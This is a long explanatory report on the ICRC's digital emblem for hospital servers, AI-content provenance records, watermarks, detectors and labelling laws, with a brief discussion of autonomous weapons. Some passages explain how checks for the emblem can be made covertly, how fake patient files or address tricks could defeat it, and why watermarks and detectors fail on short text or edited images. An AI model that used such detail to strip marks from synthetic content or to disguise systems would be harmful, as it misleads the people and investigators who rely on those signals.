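The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, updated in 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank. Landmines fit the definition. The paper does not cover decision-support tools like Maven, or the Minab strike if, as reported, people had approved the coordinates to which the missiles were sent.

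The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful. They must decide whether an object is a military target and whether a person is protected, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and judge whether any machine processes they use are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. They can't delegate these judgements to a machine, and they remain accountable for them.

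These judgements depend on facts that can change quickly. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. A soldier who was a lawful target a few seconds ago may now be wounded or surrendering. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when, so the ICRC says they must assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

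That is feasible only if the weapon's task is tightly limited. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long and over how large an area they could operate, and require human supervisors who could intervene in time. These limits would form a legal envelope much like the one Robbins proposed for opaque machines, and would reduce the number of cases in which a weapon had to recognise an emblem.

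One objection is that people make terrible judgements too, as the Minab strike shows. A capable model with recent pictures might have done better than staff who relied on an old database. The ICRC's claim that context "can only be reliably assessed by humans" is partly about what machines can do, so it may become less convincing as they improve. Its argument about accountability doesn't depend on machines' accuracy, because an army can punish a commander, but not a missile, for a reckless attack.

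An emblem reader is compatible with this position if it can only call off strikes that a person has already judged lawful. A weapon that treated the lack of an emblem as proof that a target was military would be making the judgement that the ICRC reserves for people.

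## A digital emblem that an attacker can check in secret

A red cross on a hospital's roof is no use to someone who attacks the hospital's computers from another country. The attacker may know only a network address, and the server behind it could hold patient records or an army's supply lists. The law that protects hospitals in war also covers their computers, so the ICRC wants to give those computers an emblem that software can read.

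### Why a server needs an emblem

The case for a digital emblem is strongest where the harm would be accidental. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retells an example from a 2022 ICRC report. State B's malware spreads by itself among the computers that manage State A's military supplies. State B discovers that some of the systems carry emblems and belong to a hospital, so it changes the malware to spare them. Without the emblems, the malware might have shut down a hospital that State B had no wish to harm.

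Aid organisations also suffer deliberate attacks. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that in 2022 hackers reached ICRC servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people. In May 2026 an attack on the UN's World Food Programme exposed data on 600,000 households in Gaza. An emblem would probably have helped less in these cases, because a thief who wants an aid organisation's data usually knows whose server it is.

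Like a painted cross, the emblem would signal existing legal protection but wouldn't block an attack. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, point out that anyone who deletes patient records or interferes with medical equipment in a war is already breaking the law.

### From a report to a prototype

The ICRC began studying the idea in 2020. According to SecurityWeek, the ICRC concluded in a 2022 report that the benefits of an emblem outweighed the risks that it would point attackers to "soft targets" and that armies would use it to disguise their own operations. In October 2024 the states party to the Geneva Conventions, together with the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, adopted a resolution that encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting them about an emblem but didn't create one.

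The ICRC compared several designs and chose the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich developed ADEM. In July 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes many of the internet's technical standards, began work on standards for digital emblems.

Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that ADEM had its first test with NATO in a 2025 military exercise. This was probably Crossed Swords, since CIOR, an association of reserve officers, lists ADEM among the research in that exercise. Crossed Swords brought 240 people from about 45 countries to Estonia to practise cyber operations (Hoover, *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners*). An exercise can show that military hackers can read an emblem,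 but not that they will respect one in a war.

The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), its director-general said that day that no recognised digital emblem yet existed. Several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, and the ICRC expects to spend several more years testing and refining it. Because the emblem is still a prototype as of late 2026, no hospital can count on an attacker to look for one.

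States will also have to write the emblem into the law of war. They could amend the technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which already describes the flashing blue light that identifies medical aircraft at night. They could instead negotiate a new protocol, but that would take longer.

Support for the project is fairly broad. Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Microsoft and the Saudi government among the partners at the launch. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that in November a conference in China selected the project as an "outstanding case". Broad support matters because the emblem will work only if the cyber units of rival states read it, but a government can support the project without ordering its hackers to respect the emblem.

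### What the standards draft requires

The working group has to agree on requirements before moving on to an architecture and then a protocol. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements in a June 2026 draft, which the group has since revised.

First, a reader must be able to find out whether a server has an emblem. The group is starting with servers that have a domain name, such as records.hospital.example. The reader would look for the emblem in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers already use to turn domain names into internet addresses. The group's charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, leaves out QR codes and Bluetooth for now.

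The reader must also be able to validate the emblem, which means confirming that it is genuine and that the issuer made it for this particular server. The issuer needs authorisation from a state, another party to the conflict or some other body competent under international law.

No central authority may control who uses the emblem. Hinck and colleagues suggested that the ICRC do this for their radio emblem, but the ICRC doesn't want such a role for the digital emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that, as with painted emblems, the authority responsible for each user should decide when and where to display it. A central register would also give an enemy a single system to attack and governments a single organisation to pressure.

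A hospital must be able to remove its emblem if it thinks the emblem is attracting attacks. After removal, a reader who checks the server should find nothing, whereas a reader would still find an expired emblem. An enemy could keep a copy of a removed emblem and present it again later, so emblems also need to expire soon after they are issued.

Finally, nobody should be able to detect when someone checks for the emblem. The ICRC calls this *covert inspection*. People in a hospital don't know who is looking at the cross on their roof, and the digital emblem is supposed to work the same way.

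Fainchtein and colleagues explain the last requirement by considering what an attacker wants. An army planning to attack military servers will pay attention to emblems only if it is confident that those servers can't carry fake ones and that checking for an emblem won't warn the target. If checks were visible, an army could put emblems on its own systems to detect attackers.

Even a small chance of detection matters when an attacker checks many machines. Suppose an army has secretly gained access to 50 computers, and each check has a 5% chance of revealing the army's presence. The chance that at least one check reveals it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, so the army will probably prefer not to check. At 0.1% per check, that chance falls to about 5%, which the army might accept.

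The draft doesn't require perfect secrecy. It may be enough for the reader to hide among many people making similar requests, but each design must specify who could notice a check and under what conditions.

### How ADEM works

Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes a design that uses digital signatures, like the certificate proposed for the radio emblem. Linker is ADEM's lead designer, and the specification is his own proposal, not a document of the working group. A hospital that wanted to mark its records server would go through these steps:

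1. The hospital writes a short statement with the server's domain name or network address and the dates between which the statement is valid. It signs the statement with a secret key, and the result is the emblem. The one in Linker's example lasts about 31 days.
2. An authority, such as a government or an aid organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain addresses or set a maximum lifetime for the emblems.
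3. The hospital puts a fingerprint of its main key in a web certificate, which then appears in the public logs that record such certificates. The hospital therefore can't secretly use different keys with different readers, or later deny that a key was its own.
4. The hospital distributes the emblem and the endorsement through DNS or through one of two other common internet protocols, ICMP (used by the "ping" command) and UDP.
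5. The reader checks the signatures, the dates and the limits in the endorsement.

If the ministry's endorsement covers only names ending in hospital.example, the hospital can mark a new server under that name without asking anyone. If it tries to mark a server at army.example, the emblem fails the check.

The check has eight possible results, ranging from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by an authority whose key the verifier already trusts. A military unit might trust only the keys of its own government and allies. This is a problem in a war, because many of the hospitals it must not attack will be endorsed by the enemy. ADEM allows several authorities to endorse the same hospital, so a neutral state or an aid organisation could add an endorsement that both sides trust.

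The specification is too lenient at the bottom of this scale. It generally treats a server as protected unless the result is "invalid", so even an unsigned statement, which anyone could write, would seem to be enough. Linker strongly advises readers not to accept an emblem just because it has a signature from an unknown key. An army would need to make that advice a fixed rule, or an enemy could easily mark all its own servers as protected.

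Using a common channel helps an attacker check for an emblem in secret. DNS queries usually pass through a server shared by many users, so the hospital sees that server's address and not the attacker's. But few people other than emblem readers have a reason to request an emblem record, so at first there might be few other requests for the attacker's to blend in with. Researchers or aid organisations could add more by requesting emblems routinely.

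Only a server used solely for protected purposes may carry an emblem. This excludes a rented server that hosts a clinic's appointment system alongside ordinary businesses' websites. Small clinics may depend most on such servers. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that some organisations might also lack the money or technical skill to adopt the emblem. The emblem could therefore be least common among the organisations with the weakest defences.

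### When neither side is honest

ADEM's signatures make an emblem hard to forge, but they bind it only weakly to the machine it protects. They tie the emblem to an address, and the people who run a network decide which machine answers at each address. Liskij and colleagues point out that a dishonest administrator could put a military computer behind a hospital's address, or pass its traffic through a hospital's machine. Someone checking from outside would still find a genuine, current and properly endorsed emblem.

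Liskij and colleagues therefore assume that both sides will cheat. The administrator wants to pass off military machines as protected and to catch anyone who checks, while the attacker wants to use the check to learn about the machine. They require an emblem to have three properties:

- *Binding integrity*: nobody can produce an emblem that makes an unprotected device appear protected.
- *Verification obliviousness*: nobody can detect a check, including the administrator and the organisation that issued the emblem.
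- *Security preservation*: the check reveals no other private information about the device.

These are hard to achieve together. The known ways to confirm which physical machine is at the other end of a connection need that machine's cooperation, and often someone near it, so using them would reveal that an attacker is checking.

The *oblivious digital token* is designed for an attacker who already has a program running secretly on a device and needs to know whether the device is protected. An organisation such as the ICRC installs software in a sealed part of the device's processor, which even the administrator can't alter. Whenever any program on the device opens an encrypted connection, the sealed software reads a few randomly chosen places in that program's memory and computes a fingerprint, *w*, from them. The attacker knows what its own program's memory should contain, so it can compute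 the expected fingerprint, *w′*. If the two match, the sealed software and the attacker's program are on the same device.

The two sides compare the fingerprints without revealing them. In simplified form, the sealed software sends a random value u. The attacker's server picks a secret random number s and replies with v = gˢu^w′, where g is a public constant. The sealed software picks its own secret number t and sends back y = gᵗ and z = vᵗu^(−wt). Substituting for v gives:

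z = gˢᵗ · u^((w′ − w)t)

If w′ equals w, the last factor is 1 and z equals yˢ, which the attacker can check. If they differ, the last factor hides w, and the attacker learns only that its guess was wrong. The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly compute s from gˢ.

The comparison stays secret because v looks random. Every encrypted connection begins with the two sides exchanging random numbers, so the attacker can send v in place of one. The sealed software responds the same way to every server, and neither it nor the administrator can distinguish an attacker's number from an ordinary website's.

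To cheat, the administrator would have to guess which parts of the program's memory the sealed software would read, and copy them from a military machine to the protected one before it read them. Liskij and colleagues used an automated prover to show that the binding holds, assuming that nobody can break the sealed hardware or copy the program's whole memory in time.

The protection slows the device down. In tests on a laptop, opening a connection took about 20 milliseconds normally and 164 with the token. A person loading one page would hardly notice, but a program that opened 100 connections one after another would take 14 seconds longer. The attacker's server took less than a millisecond longer.

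Dependence on special hardware is a bigger obstacle. The prototype uses a feature that Intel has kept in its server processors but is dropping from its PC processors. The scheme doesn't work on virtual machines in the cloud, which many organisations rent instead of owning servers. Researchers have extracted secret keys from this type of hardware before, and anyone who did so here could copy the emblem onto other machines.

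The scheme also requires the attacker to break into a hospital's computer to find out that it belongs to a hospital. This suits malware that has already spread too far. It is a poor way to choose targets, because the law requires armies not to interfere with medical services at all, and a secret program can crash a machine by accident. Liskij and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use both systems. An attacker could then look for an ADEM emblem from outside and stay out if it found one. It would use the token only on machines that its software had already reached.

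### Secret checks and later proof

After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators will want to know whether the attacker saw the emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof. The lowest shows that a valid emblem was available at the time, the next that the attacker also retrieved it, and the highest that the attacker verified it.

If checks are secret, a hospital can't have evidence of the two higher levels, because any record that showed it who had retrieved the emblem would also warn it of a possible attack. The attacker could keep such a record privately, but would be very unlikely to disclose it after destroying a hospital's files.

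An honest attacker might also want proof that it checked for an emblem, for example if an army attacks a server after finding no emblem and the server turns out to belong to a clinic. Liskij and colleagues leave open how to turn the exchange with an oblivious token into a record the attacker couldn't have forged. Even a genuine record of a check that found no emblem wouldn't show that the device was unprotected, because the administrator might have blocked the token.

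The lowest level of proof may be enough to hold an army responsible. According to the draft, armed forces must check whether the systems they act against bear an emblem, so an army could not easily excuse itself by saying it hadn't looked. An independent organisation could retrieve every public emblem once an hour and keep dated copies without revealing who else had looked.

Such copies are good evidence only if the hospital's server gives everyone the same answer. The draft leaves this to the rules for each type of emblem. If those rules allow selective answers, a government could show an emblem to the monitor and hide it from the enemy, then accuse the enemy of ignoring it. A server should therefore show a protective emblem to everyone or to no one.

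### Whether an emblem attracts attacks

Anyone on the internet can look up a digital emblem, including criminals who lock hospitals' files and demand a ransom, so some worry that emblems could attract attacks. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that people might have had a similar fear in 1864, that marking ambulances would draw more fire, but that the opposite happened.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Soldiers in 1864 gained little by shooting at an ambulance, whereas a criminal can profit by holding to ransom the files a hospital needs to treat patients. Also, only people nearby can see a painted cross, while a digital emblem can be checked from anywhere. Duguin notes that some states target aid organisations because they oppose their work, and an emblem would confirm to these states that they had found the right server. He still thinks the emblem is a good way to reduce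 targeted attacks in conflicts, as long as organisations keep up their other defences.

Whether the emblem helps a hospital depends on who attacks it. Suppose that without the emblem, a hospital would face 10 attacks a year from armies or their stray malware and 40 from criminals. If the emblem halves the first group, it prevents 5 attacks a year. But if it also increases criminal attacks by more than 5, or an eighth, the hospital is worse off.

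A digital emblem would probably add little to the risk of criminals attacking a well-known hospital, because they can already find its servers from its name and website. An emblem reveals more about an aid organisation's database on an anonymous server in a data centre, but an army is also most likely to hit that kind of database by mistake. The organisation has to judge each server separately, and it can remove an emblem if it changes its mind.

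Removing an ADEM emblem may not erase every trace of it, because the public logs would still contain the certificate that the organisation used to commit to its key. Attackers could perhaps use the logs to list participating organisations, though not every server they had marked. An organisation that needs to keep its presence in a country secret should consider this before it joins.

### What an automated attack tool would have to do

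Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals become more important as cyber operations become more automated. A person attacking one server has time to find out who owns it, but a self-spreading program can reach thousands of machines its makers know nothing about. The program has to decide what to do on each one.

To honour the emblem, such a program would have to check each new machine for one before doing anything harmful there, and check again before later attacks, because a hospital may have added an emblem since. Its makers would have to decide in advance which authorities it trusts, and make it stop when it finds a valid emblem, even if its instructions are to disable everything on the network.

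The hardest cases are inside a hospital's network. A patient monitor may have no public domain name, so the discovery method the IETF is developing would find nothing. ADEM can also mark ranges of network addresses, but a program on an isolated network might be unable to retrieve the emblem. If the program treats a failed search as permission, it will attack the monitor. A safer program would do no damage until it had established by other means that the machine was military.

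An attack tool with a capable AI model could look for those other means itself. Patient files and medical software are good evidence of a hospital. Under the either-can-stop rule, the tool would withdraw if it found either these or an emblem. That would protect many unmarked clinics, but it would also let an army protect a military server by filling it with fake patient files, which are much easier to produce than a fake signed emblem. Attackers may therefore be reluctant to adopt the rule.

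A tool that secretly checks for emblems looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, so it is difficult to find out which tools comply. The best evidence would come from captured copies. Security researchers routinely take malware apart, and they could find out whether it included a check and what it was supposed to do when it found an emblem.

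## Provenance records and watermarks for images, sound and text

A digital signature can authenticate a photograph as well as a hospital's server. Usually a platform or newsroom checks the photograph's signature to learn whether the file came from a camera or an AI model. Files are harder to mark than servers in one respect, because the mark has to survive routine copying, cropping and compression even when no one is trying to cheat.

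### Recognising AI content without a mark

Marks on images matter largely because software can't reliably recognise AI images from their content alone. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten specialised image detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose models did better, catching 51.9% and wrongly flagging 5.6%. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

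If a platform received 10,000 pictures, 500 of them made with AI, Gemini-3.8-Flash would flag about 450. Two thirds of those flags would be correct, and it would miss 200 AI images. An average specialised detector would flag about 1,240 pictures, nearly nine in ten of them genuine photographs.

Good results on older tests don't carry over. A detector called PE-518 averaged 95% accuracy on eight earlier collections but only 60.6% on this one (both figures average its accuracy on AI images and on photographs). One difficulty is small edits, which leave most of the picture genuine. In one case that Yu and colleagues include, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared.

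The general-purpose models partly relied on other evidence. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. On 126 images with surrounding material such as a post's text, GPT-5.6-sol caught 62% when given everything and 34% when given only the picture. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and Yu and colleagues kept the models' reasoning off or low where they could, so a platform willing to pay for more reasoning might get better results.

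Images from newer AI generators are harder to detect. Most of the 15 published detectors in *AIGI-26* (2026) performed at about chance on pictures from modern generators, and three missed at least 99.8% of the AI images. Retraining on modern pictures doesn't fully solve the problem. One retrained detector scored 66.1% on a different collection, and another scored 49.7%. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found the same trend in 10,866 AI images from X posts with Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. Detectors caught a smaller share of these images each year from 2023 to 2025, while their false alarms stayed fairly stable.

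Text detectors are much better than this. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Two flagged none of 495 human passages, and the third flagged 19. All three caught almost everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. But when the models imitated a particular author's style after seeing five passages, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. A teacher with one suspicious essay would still be unwise to treat a detector's verdict as proof, because even zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%, or 60 wrongly accused students in 10,000.

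### What a provenance record contains

A *provenance record* is a signed statement attached to a file that says where it came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. It calls the records Content Credentials. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports them. The process, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes it, goes roughly like this:

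1. **Capture.** The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, which include details of the camera and a small copy of the picture.
2. **Hash.** The camera runs the picture's data through a function that turns it into a short string of digits. Changing one pixel would give a completely different string. The calculation skips the part of the file set aside for the record, since the record doesn't exist yet.
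3. **Claim.** The camera lists the assertions, including the hash, in a single document called a claim.
4. **Signature.** The camera signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder. If possible it also gets a time-stamp from an independent authority. Without one, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.
5. **Edits.** The photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program checks the old record and notes the result, then writes a new claim with a new hash, lists the original picture as an "ingredient" and signs with its own key.
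6. **Checking.** The newspaper's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

The cropped file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so the newspaper can't repeat the check on it and has to trust the editing program's note that the camera's record was valid. The chain also has a gap if the photographer crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, and the old hash then no longer matches. Another program can sign the cropped version afterwards, but its signer then implicitly vouches for a crop that the record doesn't mention.

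A valid record with a trusted signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these assertions about this file, and that nobody has changed the file or the assertions since. The signer is normally the maker of the camera or program, not the photographer, and the core standard leaves out people's identities, partly to protect their privacy.

A C2PA signer takes responsibility for only some of the information in a file. The standard separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, such as text that a person typed in. If a file's ordinary metadata includes GPS coordinates, the hash can protect them from later changes, but the signer is responsible for their accuracy only if it copies them into the assertions it created. Software that displays "verified" next to a map without checking which kind of assertion it has found may wrongly imply that the signer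 vouched for the location.

### A watermark in the choice of words

Text tends to lose its provenance record when somebody pastes it elsewhere. The standard allows software to hide a record in text as invisible characters, but a retyped copy won't contain them. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. In text, the signal is in the choice of words.

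Researchers at the University of Maryland published the best-known scheme for watermarking text in 2023. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to pick a random subset of the vocabulary, then raises the probability of every token in it. The subset changes at every step, so the text doesn't favour any particular word overall and most readers don't notice the watermark.

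The detector has the key, so it can reconstruct each subset and count how many tokens fall in theirs. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. If the subset is a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should have about γT hits. For g hits, the detector computes how many standard deviations the count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens has 90 hits. An unmarked text would have about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. So z is (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. An unmarked text would score this high less than once in a billion times, as long as its hits are independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each of them only once.

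A short text gives much weaker evidence. With the same share of hits, a text of 20 tokens has 9 instead of the expected 5, and z is only 2.1. About 4% of unmarked texts of that length would score at least as high by chance. A detector that requires a z of 4 would need about 75 tokens at this share of hits, so it couldn't be used on most headlines and many social media posts. The threshold can't be much lower, because even at 4, about 6 in 100,000 unmarked texts of 200 tokens pass by chance. A platform that checked ten million such texts a day would wrongly flag about 600 of them.

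The other problem is that text with little choice of wording is hard to watermark. Suppose two words are equally suitable and only one is in the subset. A typical nudge multiplies that word's odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. But if the model is copying a phone number, and the correct next digit has a probability of 99% and isn't in the subset, the same nudge raises the combined probability of the alternatives from 1% to only 7%. This weak effect is desirable, since a stronger nudge would produce wrong phone numbers.

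Computer code, legal quotations and recipes are full of such forced choices. If 80% of the tokens in a text are forced and hit the subset only by chance, while the rest hit it 45% of the time, the overall share is 29%. In 200 tokens that gives 58 hits and a z of 1.3, which in practice is no evidence. Reaching a z of 4 would take about 1,900 tokens.

An AI company can avoid the problem by logging what its models write and comparing suspicious text with the log. This leaves the text unmarked, but it works about as badly as a watermark for a forced phrase, since many people write the same phrase independently. It also means storing customers' text, which some of them would surely object to.

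### A watermark in pixels and sound

Images have more room for a hidden signal, because a picture has millions of pixels and people don't notice tiny changes in their brightness. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known system in use. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a version that adds the watermark after the image model has finished the picture. A second program, the encoder, alters the pixels slightly, and a matching decoder later checks for the watermark. Designers usually train the two together, distorting the picture between encoding and decoding, for example by compressing or cropping it, so that the encoder learns to put the signal where it will survive.

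The watermark can also carry a small message, or payload. Twenty bits are enough to distinguish about a million models, customers or pictures. A longer message spreads the same faint signal over more bits, so each bit is harder to recover from a damaged copy. Google also has to decide what counts as a detection and when the decoder should give no answer.

Adding the watermark afterwards lets one encoder serve any image generator. But the generator also works without the encoder, so anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave the encoder out. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code of practice recommends building the watermark into the model, which makes it harder to leave out.

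The same method works for sound, with changes too quiet for people to hear. It is especially useful against cloned voices, which often reach their victims through phone calls. A call transmits no file that could carry a provenance record, so only a mark in the sound itself can reach the listener. Phone networks also save data by discarding details that listeners won't miss, so the watermark has to be in the part they keep.

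A provenance record can hold a long and precise history of a picture, but platforms often delete the record by accident when they convert the picture to another format. A watermark usually survives the conversion but can hold very little information. C2PA therefore lets issuers combine them by putting a reference number in the watermark. If the record is missing, software can use the number to fetch a copy from an online store. Software can also search the store for a picture with a similar fingerprint, which is a summary of visual features, though a close match may be a different picture.

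### Marking what is synthetic and certifying what is authentic

Marking synthetic content, so that readers can recognise the output of an AI model, is a separate project from certifying authentic content, so that they can recognise a photograph from a real camera. People often discuss the two as one, which is understandable because C2PA's standard serves both. A record has a field for the type of source, and an issuer can fill it in for an AI model as easily as for a camera.

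Cheats want to avoid marks that label media as synthetic, but they want marks that label it as authentic. Someone who fakes a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, for example, would like it to carry an "authentic" mark and no "synthetic" one. Cheats therefore remove synthetic marks and forge authentic ones, and preventing removal requires quite different defences from preventing forgery.

Marking synthetic content depends on AI companies, whose customers rarely ask for it. Marks can help a company keep its own models' output out of its training data, and a reputation for openness may please regulators. But a company that marks its output when its competitors don't could lose customers who prefer unmarked pictures, some of them for innocent reasons. This is a fair argument for requiring marks by law, though a determined deceiver can still pick a model whose makers ignore the law.

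Certifying authentic content needs less compulsion because the people who do the work benefit from it. A news agency can sell pictures that its clients trust, and an insurance customer can prove that a car was dented. C2PA gives the example of someone who films police violence and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation can remove the person's identity from the record and still show a court that the footage is otherwise intact. However, certification helps only people with suitable equipment, and most of the world's authentic photographs will come from people without it.

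Neither project establishes whether a picture is misleading. A museum might use AI to show what a Roman harbour probably looked like and say so in the caption. That picture is correctly marked as synthetic and deceives nobody. But if somebody posts the photographer's picture of the flooded street five years later and says it shows yesterday's storm, the post is false, even though every pixel is genuine and the camera's signature is still valid. Yu and colleagues had to separate such cases when they built their test, because a misdated photograph can support a false story without any use of AI.

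A provenance record could expose this lie, since it may contain a trusted time-stamp from five years ago, but the platform would have to show the date and someone would have to compare it with the post. A badge that only distinguishes "AI" from "camera" would make things worse, because it would make a false claim look more trustworthy. A date would not help with a picture of thirty protesters framed to look like a crowd of thousands. For that, a reader needs other pictures of the same event, or a witness.

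### The labelling laws

Three of the most important laws on AI labels are now in force. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the images, sound, video and text that their AI systems generate. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so the grace period has only just ended.

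The duty to add visible labels is separate and narrower. People who use AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. EBU Spotlight (2026) states that all AI-generated or modified content now requires a label in the EU, which is too broad if "label" means a visible one.

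The Act doesn't specify how to mark content, but a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, does. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show they comply with the law, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

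The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but according to the code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements for content that may spread online. DLA Piper (2026) reports that, under the code, most content should therefore carry at least two layers of marking. The main two are signed metadata, such as a C2PA record, and a watermark that people can't perceive. Fingerprints and logs may supplement them but aren't enough on their own. Using both main layers makes sense for images because they fail for different reasons. It helps less with a two-line text message, which loses its metadata when someone copies it and has too few words for a watermark.

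China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content came into force on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label the content as AI-generated if they find a mark. If there is no mark but the user declares that the content is synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. The scheme thus relies on machine judgement only when there is no mark or declaration, and it uses a less certain label when the evidence is weaker.

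California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the main European duty. It covers images, video and sound, but not text, and applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users in total. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public tool that detects their own output. Amendments passed in 2025 extend the law to large platforms from January 2027 and to makers of new cameras and phones from January 2028. Until then, California and the EU regulate mostly the companies that add marks. The EU's Article 50 doesn't require platforms to keep the marks on content they receive.

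Early compliance with the duty to provide a detector was poor. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies in August 2026 for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The testers found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made. A company's own images are much easier to recognise than AI images in general, because the company controls both the mark and the tool that reads it.

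### What happens to marks on platforms

According to C2PA, more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. This shows wide interest, but it is a poor measure of how many pictures reach the public with a readable record. Tests with actual uploads are more useful, and their results have been discouraging.

According to the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The original had a valid provenance record that included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". None of the platforms kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube showed any indication of the video's origin.

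Indicator has run two larger audits. In the autumn of 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. It repeated the exercise with more than 200 new images and videos for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026:

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
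| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. All these figures date from before the European and Californian duties began, so they can't show whether the laws are working.

A label is lost if any one of several steps fails. If AI tools mark 80% of their output, 70% of those marks survive the upload, and the platform reads and displays 90% of the surviving marks, only about half of the content is labelled. Some of the failures in Indicator's audit began at the first step, because Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA records to pictures from its own AI site, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The result also depended on which device Indicator used for the upload.

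The system can work when the companies involved do their part. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's tools in the March audit. The IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry and has an interest in the success of such marks, but the result supports its view that a lack of will is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

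These audits used content that the testers had made with well-known tools and hadn't tried to disguise. Posts that spread falsehoods are labelled much less often. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated content in 24% of the misleading posts it sampled on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. More than 83% of those AI-generated posts had no label. Some probably lost a mark on the way to viewers, which better platforms could prevent, and others may have come from tools that never added one.

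## Signals addressed to software agents

An AI agent that opens a web page reads the marks that the site's owner left for machines along with the prices, the small print and everything else. Unlike a watermark detector, which can only find a mark or miss it, the agent can use the rest of the page to judge whether a mark makes sense, and it can fill gaps in the marks or overrule them. But the marks and the page both reach the agent as text, which causes problems that barcode scanners don't have.

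### What a website can tell a machine

The oldest of these signals is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can ask one named crawler (a program that collects pages automatically), or all crawlers, to keep out of parts of the site. Nothing enforces the request, so it works only if the crawler's operator fetches the file and chooses to obey it.

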